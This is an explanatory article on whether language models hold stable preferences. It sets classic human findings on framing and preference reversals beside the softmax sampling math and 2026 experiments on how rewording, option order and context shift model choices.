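# Do language models have stable preferences? Framing, context and preference reversals

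## How people construct preferences, and how a language model chooses

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) reports that framing changes how the language model GPT-4.1 chooses between a sure partial rescue and a gamble on rescuing everything. When the question describes the outcomes as things saved, the model takes the sure option every time. When it describes the same outcomes as things lost, the model takes the gamble in about three out of five trials.

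A language model is a program that continues text. People consult language models about money, health and work, and increasingly let them bargain and buy on their behalf. Many of these tasks involve trade-offs that no fact can settle, so any leanings the model has will affect the result. A preference is a disposition to favour one option over another, and it can be observed in choices, ratings or prices. Whether a language model has preferences that remain stable when the question changes is a fairly new problem, but the concepts for stating it come from economics and psychology, where researchers first studied the question in people.

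### The classical picture

Economists traditionally model a person as having a ranking of all the options. The ranking is complete, meaning that for any two options the person either prefers one or is indifferent. It is also transitive, meaning that a person who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. On this view, a question about the options measures a preference that already exists.

Measuring a preference only makes sense if the result does not depend on how the options are described. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call this requirement invariance, and remark that it is so basic that theorists tend to assume it without stating it as an axiom. It requires that two descriptions lead to the same choice if the chooser would, on reflection, consider them the same problem, even if the chooser never actually reflects on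 them.

Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, distinguishes two requirements. Under description invariance, a preference must stay the same when the options are described in logically equivalent ways. Under procedure invariance, different ways of asking, such as choosing, pricing and rating, must reveal the same preference. Physical weighing meets the second requirement because a pan balance, which compares two objects directly, and a sliding scale, which measures them one at a time, give the same order. A preference reversal violates either requirement. The chooser prefers X to Y under one description or way of asking, but Y to X under another that should give the same answer.

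### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known breach of description invariance is the disease problem in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 students to imagine an outbreak that threatens to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. Under the first, "200 people will be saved". The second offers a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the sure programme. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people die. Under the second, there is a one-third probability that nobody dies and a two-thirds probability that all 600 do. Only 22% of this group chose the sure programme.

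Tversky and Kahneman explain the shift by prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate risks. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording can change even when the outcomes stay the same. Each further life or dollar gained or lost counts for less than the one before. As a rough illustration, suppose the value of saving lives is the square root of the number saved. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, about 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, about 8.2, so the sure programme looks better. If deaths are valued as negative square roots, 400 certain deaths count as −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths as about −16.3, so the gamble looks better.

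Studies of language models mostly use "frame" to mean one of several descriptions of the same options or outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman used it to mean the chooser's own conception of the problem, which depends partly on the wording and partly on the chooser's norms, habits and personal characteristics.

The two versions of the disease problem are arguably not quite equivalent. As Chandramouli and Gernand point out, the first gives only the number of people the programme saves, while the second specifies that 400 will die. A reader who thinks the first leaves the fate of the other 400 open can choose differently in the two versions without contradiction. This objection has less force against a medical example in Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 paper, in which both versions give complete statistics for two lung cancer treatments. When the figures counted survivors, 18% of respondents favoured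 radiation over surgery, compared with 44% when they counted deaths. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible to this effect than patients.

Both examples compare different groups of people, so they show that choices shifted overall but not which individuals would have contradicted themselves. In another of the 1981 problems, each of 150 respondents made two choices side by side, one about gains and one about losses. Together, the choices made by 73% of them gave a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. They could have picked a combination that wins $250 or loses $750 with the same probabilities, which is better whether they win or lose. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other people the two combinations with the sums already worked out, all 86 chose the better one.

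### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found a violation of procedure invariance in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They built pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the "P bet" gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. The "$ bet" gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average payoff of $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

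The students chose the P bet roughly half the time, but mostly asked more for the $ bet. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) later put a higher price on the $ bet every time they had chosen the P bet. The students rated their preferences as just as strong when they reversed them as when they did not.

Preferences reverse because the two tasks bring different things to mind. A price is a sum of money, so people setting one start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward for the odds, usually not far enough. When they compare bets directly, they have no such starting point and give more weight to the probabilities. In later work that Slovic reviews, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners, which do not translate as directly into a price.

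The students in the first experiment only imagined the bets. In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money after answering every question three times, and 11 of them still reversed their preferences at least sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to persuade these 11 to change their answers. Six agreed after a little persuasion. Three agreed only after seeing a "money pump", a cycle of trades in which they would lose their winnings by following their own stated prices and choices. The other two insisted that their answers showed how they really felt.

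The economists David Grether and Charles Plott later ran an experiment designed to discredit the finding, but reproduced it. Reversals eventually disappeared in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, so people can learn to be consistent about bets under those conditions. This doesn't show that they had a consistent ranking beforehand.

### Construction and noise

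Slovic concludes from these results that people's preferences are often "constructed—not merely revealed" when someone asks for them. People put a constructed preference together while answering, from whatever the question makes salient, rather than reading it off a stored ranking. Slovic opens with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the evidence favours the third umpire's view.

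The claim that people construct their preferences is limited to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as gambles, careers and surgical treatments, where there is no "master list" to consult. It doesn't cover obvious choices, such as $20 over $10.

The claim that people construct preferences is also stronger than the claim that their answers are noisy. Someone with a fixed ranking may still misread a question or choose carelessly between two options they value almost equally. These errors make answers inconsistent, but they should not vary systematically with the form of the question, and they average out over many answers. Construction predicts reversals in a particular direction, which averaging will not remove.

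Lichtenstein and Slovic formally tested the noise hypothesis. Their model assumes that a person truly prefers the P bet with some probability p, which is the same for choices and prices, and that each task has its own error rate. Under these assumptions, p(1 − p) can be calculated from how often each of the four possible combinations of answers occurs. In the first experiment the result was 0.295, which is impossible because p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25. If p is set to one half, the value that comes closest, the two kinds of reversal would have to be equally common. But people chose the P bet and priced the $ bet higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%.

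Inconsistent answers can also have other sources. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) study the human ratings that developers use to train language models. They distinguish constructed preferences from "non-attitudes", where someone answers out of politeness or duty without having an opinion, and from artifacts of a badly designed question. A constructed preference still gives partial information, because it shows which considerations the person weighs once they come to mind, while a non-attitude gives none. The distinction is also useful for language models, because they nearly always answer when asked.

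### From prompt to choice

At one level, we know completely how a model arrives at an answer. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that offers two portfolios. Option A has an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and Option B has an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The prompt ends where the letter of the chosen option should come. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, including the letters A and B. A rule called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the letter drawn is the model's choice.

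If a and b are the logits of the two letters, and all other tokens have negligible scores, softmax gives

P(A) = exp(a/T) / (exp(a/T) + exp(b/T))

where T is a positive number called the temperature, which the user or developer can usually set. With the whole vocabulary in play, the denominator has one such term for every token. (Economists will recognise a random utility model, in which each option has a fixed value plus a random disturbance.) Only the gap between the logits matters, since adding the same amount to both leaves the probabilities as they were.

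If a = 2 and b = 1, the model picks A in 73% of draws at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the token with the highest logit. Raising it without limit makes every token in the vocabulary equally likely, and the output becomes gibberish.

Temperature directly controls one kind of noise in a model's choices, whereas in people that noise has to be inferred. A low temperature makes a model's preferences repeatable but doesn't make them stable. Suppose that rewording the question lowers A's logit from 2 to 0 while B's stays at 1. At a temperature of 1, the share of A falls from 73% to 27%. Near zero, it falls from about 100% to about 0%, because the model almost always picks the option with the higher logit. When the preference is strong, the same change in logits can have little effect on the choices. If A's logit starts 5 above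 B's and the rewording lowers it by 2, the share of A at a temperature of 1 falls from 99% to 95%, and someone who sees only the choices may well miss the change.

The process described so far applies to a model that answers immediately. Many models now write out their reasoning first, and each token they write becomes part of the input used to compute the next logits. The final choice therefore depends on both the question and the model's own reasoning about it. Because each token of that reasoning is sampled randomly, two runs may reach the final letter through different arguments, and the logits at the last step give the probability of each answer only for the argument written in that run.

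Reasoning can also remove the effect of a frame. Tversky and Kahneman noted in 1986 that invariance would hold if people translated every description into one standard form before evaluating it, or if they ranked gambles by their average payoff. Some models behave much as if they ranked gambles this way. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between gambles and found that they fell into two clusters, conversational models and reasoning models. The order of the options and gain or loss wording strongly affected the conversational models' choices but hardly affected those of the reasoning models. The leading reasoning models chose almost exactly as a maximiser of expected payoff would.

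However, these were numerical gambles, in which the answer can be calculated. Calculation can't settle the disease problem, because the two programmes save the same number of people on average. Asking for an explanation also changed the choices, more so in conversational models, but Ge and colleagues did not separate replies that explain first from those that decide first. The order is crucial because text that a language model writes after its choice cannot have influenced that choice.

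### Where the human vocabulary may not fit

The students who priced bets an hour after choosing between them could remember their choices, feel some pressure to stand by them, and defend them in an interview. A language model brings no such history to a new question unless someone supplies it. According to Anthropic's documentation for programmers, the interface to its Claude models is stateless by default, so the caller sends the full conversation with every request and may write the model's earlier replies itself. (A trial feature called message threads can keep a conversation, but only for a short time.) Experimenters often make use of this statelessness. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, for example, Wang and Zhang (2026) put each question of a voting dilemma to a model in a fresh session with no history.

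A language model could still have stable preferences even though it starts each call with no memory of its earlier answers. A pocket calculator keeps no memory of yesterday's sums, yet it gives the same answers today. People stay consistent partly by remembering what they said before, but a model's consistency across separate calls has to come from the trained network or from whatever the prompts have in common.

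The other difference is that the question is harder to separate from the chooser in a model. A person brings existing habits and character to a question's wording, whereas a model's choice is computed from the whole prompt, including the options, their order and labels, the instructions, any document that comes first, and even a made-up record of the model's past opinions. A bias toward the letter A and a preference for the option it labels both contribute to the same logit. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) found that slight rewording switched several models between accepting and rejecting a suggested default, and it therefore treats this tendency as a property of the model and the wording together.

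In one sense, a language model constructs every choice it makes, because it computes its logits afresh for each prompt. Even a model that never reversed a preference would do this. The human experiments bear on whether the model ranks the options the same way when the prompt describes them differently or asks for a price instead of a choice.

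## What stable preferences would mean for a language model

Suppose someone asks a language model a hundred times, each time in a fresh session, whether a graduate should take a permanent job or a better-paid freelance contract. The model recommends the permanent job 70 times. They then reword the question, without changing anything about either job, and ask it another hundred times. How often we should expect the model to recommend the permanent job this time depends on what produced the first set of answers. There are at least four possible explanations, and more than one can be true of the same model.

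### Four accounts of a model's choices

In the simplest account, the model stores a fixed value for each job. Each time it chooses, random noise is added to both values, and the job with the higher total wins. Rewording doesn't change the stored values, so the permanent job should again win about 70 times. If the true rate is 70%, the count will nearly always fall between 61 and 79.

The model may instead construct its preference from the prompt by a fixed rule, such as giving most weight to whatever the question describes in most detail. The rewording changes the input to this rule, so the count could fall to 40, and it would fall by about the same amount each time the comparison was repeated.

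A fixed rule can also make choices very stable if it depends only on things that rewording doesn't change. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this by offering models a choice between a sure sum of play-money "Tokens" and an even chance of 20 Tokens or nothing. It measured each model's certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the model treats as equal to the gamble. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, the certainty equivalents of OpenAI's full-size models moved towards the gamble's average payoff and varied less when the order or format of the question changed. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models increasingly calculate the average payoff, much as the leading reasoning models tested by Ge and colleagues appeared to. Consistent with this, older models came closer to the average when the prompt asked them to reason first or showed all the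 sure sums together, which makes the calculation easier.

The rule need not be to maximise the average. In some of the more realistic scenarios, a bad result had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. Models avoided the risk in these scenarios, and rewording the prompt hardly changed their choices. Rewording changed choices several times as much when the prompt left the consequences open. A model that reliably applies one rule can therefore pass a test of invariance without a stored attitude to risk.

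On another account, the model has a separate ranking for each context. It might rank jobs one way when the question reads like careers advice and another way when it reads like household budgeting. Rewording the question within one context would not affect the model's choices, but a rewording that suggests the other context would switch the entire ranking, so choices about many other jobs would change too.

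*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested a looser version of stable preferences, in which a model draws one of several rankings at random each time it answers. Seven models compared every pair from lists of 50 items, in four wordings and both orders. One list came from the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

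A single ranking with independent noise cannot produce those choice rates. With such a ranking, if X beats Y at least half the time and Y beats Z at least half the time, X must beat Z at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. Violations of this rule were larger than noise would explain in nearly all combinations of model and task, and significant violations remained when Chawla and colleagues held the wording and order fixed. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than one ranking did. But the extra rankings need not reflect different values. Explaining OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two cities has more people took the equivalent of nearly five rankings, even though that question has a correct answer.

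Finally, the model may have no preference between the jobs, only a response-form bias, which is a tendency to choose a certain word, label, position or kind of verdict regardless of content. If it tends to pick whichever job is listed first, rewording the descriptions won't change its recommendation, but swapping the order of the jobs will. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) concludes that a model whose choice flips after such a swap "is not expressing a preference".

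A model can have a preference and still be biased by the order of the options. Suppose the model's preference for a permanent job raises that job's logit by 0.5, and coming first raises either job's logit by 1. At a temperature of 1, the model recommends the permanent job 82% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second. With no preference, the figures would be 73% and 27%. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimated position bias separately when testing which tasks 20 models prefer to do.

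If an experimenter shows both orders equally often but reports only the average, a model that always picks the first option scores 50%, the same as an indifferent model. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) gives the example of a Claude Opus model whose choices of café names, colour pairings and melodies were almost evenly split. Without separate figures for each order, this result could reflect either indifference or a habit of picking the first option.

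### Softmax as a random utility model

The way a language model samples its answers is mathematically equivalent to the stored-ranking account. Buchanan and Foster show that softmax is equivalent to a random utility model whose fixed values are the logits.

Take two tokens, A and B, with logits a and b, and let T be the temperature. Add a disturbance Tx to A's logit and Ty to B's, where x and y are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution. For this distribution, the probability of a value below z is exp(−exp(−z)). A has the higher total if

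a + Tx > b + Ty, or equivalently y < x + (a − b)/T

For a given x, the probability of this is exp(−exp(−x − (a − b)/T)). Writing t for exp(−x) and k for exp(−(a − b)/T) shortens it to exp(−kt). Because x follows the Gumbel distribution, t follows the exponential distribution, with density exp(−t). Averaging over all values of t gives

P(A) = ∫ exp(−t) exp(−kt) dt = 1/(1 + k) = exp(a/T) / (exp(a/T) + exp(b/T))

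where the integral runs from zero to infinity. The last expression is the softmax formula. With more tokens, k becomes a sum with one term for each rival.

In a model with downloadable weights, economists can read these values directly, whereas in people they have to infer them from choices.

The derivation works for any softmax output, so none of this shows that a model has preferences. A model completing "The capital of Australia is" assigns logits to both Canberra and Sydney, and the same algebra turns them into "utilities", although the model is only supplying a fact. The same algebra also produces "utilities" for an untrained network with random weights and for a model that always answers A.

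To infer preferences from logits, Buchanan and Foster assume that each logit equals the option's utility multiplied by a scale factor, plus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels out when two options appear in the same prompt, but the scale factor and each option's utility must stay the same across prompts if the choices are to reveal one stable preference. A model can fail to meet these conditions, and Buchanan and Foster stress that the axioms they test are "not mechanical consequences of the architecture".

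A test of transitivity needs more than one prompt, because the logits from a single prompt are numbers, and ranking options by number is always transitive. Cycles can appear only when separate prompts compare X with Y, Y with Z, and X with Z.

A choice rate is ambiguous for a similar reason. Ghafouri and colleagues note that when a person picks one answer in 75% of contexts, a random utility model does not distinguish a weak preference from a non-attitude or a reaction to wording and order. A language model could choose A 75% of the time because its logit for A is about 1.1 higher than its logit for B under every wording, or because it always chooses A under three wordings and B under a fourth. Mikaelson and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by measuring variation between repeated runs of one prompt separately from variation between versions of that prompt.

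Two philosophical accounts of desire are also based on more than a single choice. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes dispositionalists, who identify beliefs and desires with patterns in how an agent is disposed to act. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett ask instead whether the agent's behaviour makes sense as a rational pursuit of its desires in light of its beliefs. Wang and colleagues use a similar but thinner notion, treating preferences as stable dispositions to choose, which lets them leave aside whether models are conscious. On any of these views, the evidence for a preference is a pattern across situations, and tests of invariance check for that pattern.

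### The same push on weak and strong preferences

A change of frame can reverse a weak preference but leave a strong one in place, even if it shifts the logits by the same amount in both cases. For example, it might move the logit gap between options A and B by 1 in B's favour, at a temperature of 1. If the gap starts at 0.5 in A's favour, it becomes −0.5, and A's share of the choices falls from 62% to 38%. If the gap starts at 4, it becomes 3, and A's share falls only from 98% to 95%.

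The number of reversals in an experiment therefore depends on the options as well as on the model. Even if the frame shifts every gap equally, a test full of near ties will produce many reversals and a test full of lopsided choices will produce hardly any. With a hundred answers under each frame, a fall from 62% to 38% is more than three times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), while a fall from 98% to 95% is barely larger than its own. Taking the logarithm of the odds converts each share back into a logit gap, which puts the two cases on the same scale.

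Buchanan and Foster found much the same pattern when they changed the menus in their portfolio experiments. The models ranked the options fairly consistently, but the strength of their preferences was unstable. This instability affected their choices only when they were nearly indifferent between options.

### When two descriptions are equivalent

A reversal counts against a preference only if the two descriptions are equivalent. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, the psychologists Sher and McKenzie distinguish two kinds of equivalence. Descriptions are logically equivalent if the truth of each guarantees the truth of the other, as with "a quarter full" and "three-quarters empty". They are information-equivalent if a listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. Sher and McKenzie introduced this second idea in *Information Leakage from Logically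 Equivalent Frames* (2006). They argue that rationality requires the same choice only when descriptions are information-equivalent.

Their reason is that a listener hears a speaker's statement of a fact, not the fact itself, and speakers don't choose their words at random. If speakers use a certain wording more often when some condition holds, Bayes' rule implies that hearing that wording is evidence that the condition holds.

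For instance, suppose people call a glass "half empty" 70% of the time if someone has just drunk from it, and 30% of the time if someone has just poured into it. If both histories are equally likely beforehand, then after hearing "half empty", the probability that someone drank from the glass rises from 50% to 70%. The percentages are invented, but Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018) describe this tendency in people, who usually call a glass "half full" if it started out empty.

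The leaked information can amount to a recommendation. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people gave a research team more money if they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than if they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie then asked other people to describe a team to its manager, and these people were more likely to report the number of successes when the team was impressive. The wording therefore gives the manager some evidence of how good the team is. Thibodeau and Holmes (2022) similarly explain many other framing effects as the result of ordinary reasoning about what speakers mean.

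Leakage doesn't clearly explain the disease problem, in which people choose between a sure rescue and a gamble. Each version describes both programmes in the same terms, either as lives saved or as deaths, so the wording would have to leak something that favours only one programme. McKenzie and colleagues know of no evidence establishing that it does. Another possible explanation is that the sure option is incompletely described. The psychologist Anton Kühberger eliminated the effect by stating that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that such objections explain much, because framing also affects choices between sums of money, where few readers would take a stated amount to mean "at least" that amount.

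Tversky and Kahneman's definition of invariance lets the people choosing judge what counts as the same problem, and Tversky and Kahneman expected them to want consistency. McKenzie and colleagues found that 45% of participants rated ground beef differently when the label said "85% lean" and when it said "15% fat". After seeing both labels side by side, only 15% changed their ratings. In a variant of the disease problem, people who had reversed their choice tended to say it was reasonable to answer the two versions differently.

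A language model learns from text by people who chose their words for reasons, so it may well have learned what those choices usually signal. If a user writes that 15% of patients die rather than that 85% survive, the model could reasonably infer that the treatment does worse than the alternatives. In an experiment the wording is arbitrary, but the model can't tell this from the prompt. Experimenters can partly control for such inferences by giving the missing background in both versions, such as the survival rate of the standard treatment. If the framing effect remains, an inference about the standard treatment cannot explain it.

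Even in a bare gambling task, it can be hard to say what is irrelevant. One way Mikaelson and colleagues test stability is to add a sentence telling the model that a financial advisor will review the answer. A model that then becomes more cautious has not obviously made a mistake.

### Can it be rational to respond to a frame?

In *Against extensionality*, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez (2022) argues that a person can rationally value one outcome differently under two frames while knowing that the outcome is the same. His example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's play, who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before his fleet can sail. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

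Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. Each frame brings out reasons that the other hides, and someone facing a complicated decision should be sensitive to all of them. The resulting preferences are rational because they come from a rational process. Bermúdez does not extend this defence to the classic laboratory effects, in which people usually fail to notice that the frames are equivalent and give up their conflicting preferences when someone points it out.

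In *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, Lau replies that Agamemnon's preferences hold only if all else is equal. Someone who prefers coffee to tea doesn't contradict themselves by choosing tea when the coffee is watery and overpriced. Agamemnon can likewise hold both general preferences and still reach a single verdict on this sacrifice, however he describes it.

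Bermúdez's defence also relies on the claim that people always choose between outcomes under some description. *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* (2022) objects that Agamemnon knows both descriptions pick out one outcome, so there is no reason to confine his preferences to the descriptions. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, also finds Bermúdez's argument unconvincing and says it pays too little attention to whether the frames in experiments are equivalent at all.

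Sher and McKenzie give a more sympathetic reply in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*. They agree that some framing effects are rational, but attribute this to gaps in people's rankings. Someone may value a mug at between $5 and $10 without an exact price in mind. Someone else may be torn between two duties, like the student in Sartre's example who must choose between supporting his mother and fighting the Nazis. If a person ranks neither option above the other, it is not a mistake to choose different options under different frames.

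Having no ranking is different from being indifferent. A person who is exactly indifferent between two jobs should take either one as soon as it pays a dollar more, but a person who can't rank them may still be undecided.

Bermúdez's defence is hard to apply to most experiments on language models. When a model sees only one frame per session, the experiment does not show whether it recognises that the two descriptions refer to the same outcome, so its reversals look more like the laboratory effects that Bermúdez sets aside. A test of the defence would put both descriptions in one prompt and check whether the model recognises that they refer to the same outcome and still values them differently.

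The concept of incomplete preferences is easier to apply to language models, although a forced choice hides them because the model produces logits whether or not it has a ranking. Adding a small bonus to one option may help reveal a missing ranking. If an extra dollar decides the choice between two otherwise identical jobs but barely affects the choice between two very different ones, an even split between the different jobs is probably not an exact tie.

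### Reasonable and arbitrary dependence on context

Some changes to a prompt should change a model's choice. The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" otherwise. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) points out that many, perhaps most, judgements about which of two replies is better are non-basic. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor.

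Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 "reasonable preference reversals" to test whether models take such differences into account. Each prompt comes with two possible replies and two contexts, and the better reply depends on the context. One prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better essay is the one that includes verified nutritional and historical facts under one criterion, and the one that considers the effect on the food industry under the other.

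A model that preferred the same essay under both criteria would look stable but be wrong half the time. The 2024 models judged better when they had the context, but sometimes failed to fully account for it. The contexts were not especially subtle, because Pitis and colleagues deliberately accepted fairly easy items to keep the correct answers clear.

The same detail can be relevant to one request and irrelevant to another. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) discusses replies that adapt to information about the user, such as demographics. These replies may be more useful, but they may also flatter the user or assume that they are less capable. The paper proposes making outputs ignore features of the input that are not causally relevant, though someone still has to decide which features those are.

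Mikaelson and colleagues similarly distinguish stability from consistency. A model is stable if its choices stay the same under small changes that don't alter the task, and consistent if they also stay the same under larger ones, such as a change in who receives the payoff. They consider stability desirable but think consistency is sometimes a fault.

Kimi K3 treated the gamble as worth about 9.6 Tokens when it chose for itself and about 7.8 when it chose for a human. Most people dislike risk, so the extra caution may be sensible, although it would serve a risk-loving user badly. GPT-5.6 Sol made no distinction between choosing for itself and choosing for a human.

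Kahneman and Tversky's idea was to let the chooser judge, but a language model usually chooses on someone else's behalf, so that person can judge instead. A difference in the model's choices is reasonable if that person would still accept it after seeing both prompts side by side. For example, a patient might well accept that doctors get a more technical answer, but hardly anyone would accept investment advice that depends on which fund is listed first.

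### A graded standard

Stability comes in degrees, so a claim that a preference is stable should specify which descriptions of the choice it covers. GPT-5.6 Sol's risk preference was stable across wordings but not across stakes. Its certainty equivalent for the Token gamble was the same across 37 rewordings, after Mikaelson and colleagues excluded the most extreme fifth of the results. In a similar gamble for dollars, the model was neutral about risk when the average payoff was $10, but at $10 million it would accept a sure sum about 8% below the average.

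A claim that a preference is stable must also state how strong the preference is. If no frame in a given set moves a model's logit gap by more than 1, every preference with a gap above 1 will hold under all of them. Preferences with smaller gaps may reverse, so the model can be reliable about some pairs of options and unreliable about others.

Anyone who claims that a model's preferences are stable should also specify whether they mean the order of the options or the size of the gaps between them. When a gap shrinks from 4 to 3, the order stays the same, but the odds of choosing A fall from about 55 to 1 to about 20 to 1. Someone who only needs a decision can ignore this change, but it matters to someone who uses the model's choices to work out how much more one option is worth than another.

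In the Token experiment, Claude Opus 5 valued the gamble at about 9 Tokens. That figure varied by roughly 0.9 across rewordings, and by almost 1.5 depending on whether the model saw all the sure sums together or one at a time. Opus 5 would almost certainly take a sure 14 Tokens over the gamble and turn down a sure 5 under any of these versions, but whether it would take a sure 9 depends on how the question is put.

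## Experiments that describe the same options in different words

### One vote in two wordings

Wang and Zhang asked 82 language models how they would vote in a dilemma where everyone chooses between a safe option, A, and a cooperative one, B. People who choose A survive whatever happens, while people who choose B survive only if enough others also choose B.

One version of the prompt describes the vote in terms of the individual's choice. It reads "If you choose option A, you will survive," while someone who chooses B dies if less than 50% of people choose B. The other version describes the vote in terms of which option wins a majority. If more than 50% choose A, those who chose B die, and "If more than 50% of people choose Option B, everyone will survive."

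Each model answered each version 20 times. The models chose the cooperative option in 4.3% of trials under the individual wording and 68.8% under the majority wording. These percentages are of all trials, including refusals and unclear replies. Among clear answers, the shares were 4.5% and 76.5%.

| Family | Models | Chose B, individual wording | Chose B, majority wording | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
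| Mistral | 3 | 0% | 100% | +100 |
| Llama | 7 | 0% | 85% | +85 |
| Doubao | 4 | 0% | 84% | +84 |
| Kimi | 3 | 0% | 80% | +80 |
| Claude | 14 | 0% | 71% | +71 |
| Qwen | 15 | 5% | 71% | +66 |
| Grok | 3 | 3% | 68% | +65 |
| GPT | 18 | 9% | 71% | +62 |
| GLM | 8 | 4% | 46% | +42 |
| Gemini | 4 | 0% | 38% | +38 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 25% | 35% | +10 |

The three Mistral models switched completely, as did the Claude models whenever they gave a clear answer. The Claude models declined to choose in more than a quarter of trials. The DeepSeek models went from 15 cooperative answers out of 60 to 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

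Wang and Zhang used a temperature of 0.1, at which even a small change in logits can reverse nearly every answer. The table therefore shows how often the wording changed which option the models usually chose, not how strongly they favoured it.

### Are the two wordings equivalent?

The two wordings differ at an exact tie, although Wang and Zhang describe them as logically equivalent. Under the individual wording, people who chose B survive a tie, because B did not get less than 50%. The majority wording does not specify what happens in a tie. A tie among billions of voters is so unlikely that this difference probably explains little.

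Which facts the prompt gives directly probably matters more. Only the individual wording contains an outright statement that A is safe. Someone reading the majority wording has to work this out by noticing that people who choose A survive whichever option gets the majority. But only the majority wording mentions that everyone can survive.

Reasoning before answering seems to help models fill in the missing fact. Under the majority wording, 81.1% of responses without visible reasoning were cooperative, compared with 25.4% of responses with it. Under the individual wording, the figures were 5.4% and 0.3%. The gap between the wordings was therefore about 76 percentage points without visible reasoning and 25 with it. However, this comparison only sorts existing responses by whether they showed reasoning, and the models that showed it may differ from the others in other ways.

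The best choice also depends on what other people will do. A voter who cares only about surviving can never do better than A. For a voter who counts every life equally, let N be the number of voters, q the chance that B falls short of half even with this voter's support, and r the chance that this one vote brings B up to exactly half. Choosing B costs the voter's own life with probability q, and saves about N/2 other people with probability r. It is therefore the better choice if

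rN/2 > q

If the voter thinks every level of support for B from 0% to 100% is equally likely, r is 1/N and q is about one half, so the two sides are equal. If the voter rules out anything below 40%, the left side rises to about 0.83 and the right side falls to about 0.17, which clearly favours B. If the voter is sure that B will fall well short, r is zero and A is better. A model could therefore switch from A to B because it expects a different result, even if it values its own life and other people's lives as much as before.

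The wording could reasonably change this expectation. The other voters presumably read the same question, and people who read that A guarantees survival may be more likely to choose it. This is a form of the information leakage that Sher and McKenzie describe. In YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026), a survey of 1,112 American adults, half the respondents answered a question very close to the majority wording. In this half, 64% chose the cooperative button, 19% chose the safe one and the rest were unsure. The other half saw different button colours, and 62% of them cooperated. A model that predicted that most people would cooperate under this wording would have been right, at least about Americans. YouGov did not test the individual wording, so the survey doesn't show whether people would switch as the models did.

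Single answers on a polling page show how the two wordings can prompt different reasoning. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, which used an individual wording, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the safe button because it guarantees survival. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, which used a majority wording, it chose the cooperative button and compared the vote to a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating benefits a player only if others cooperate too.

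A follow-up could separate expectations from values by adding the same forecast to both wordings, for example that B will get between 40% and 60% of the vote. If the models then made the same choices under both wordings, different expectations would explain the original gap. If the gap remained, the wording must be affecting something else, such as how much weight the models give to their own survival.

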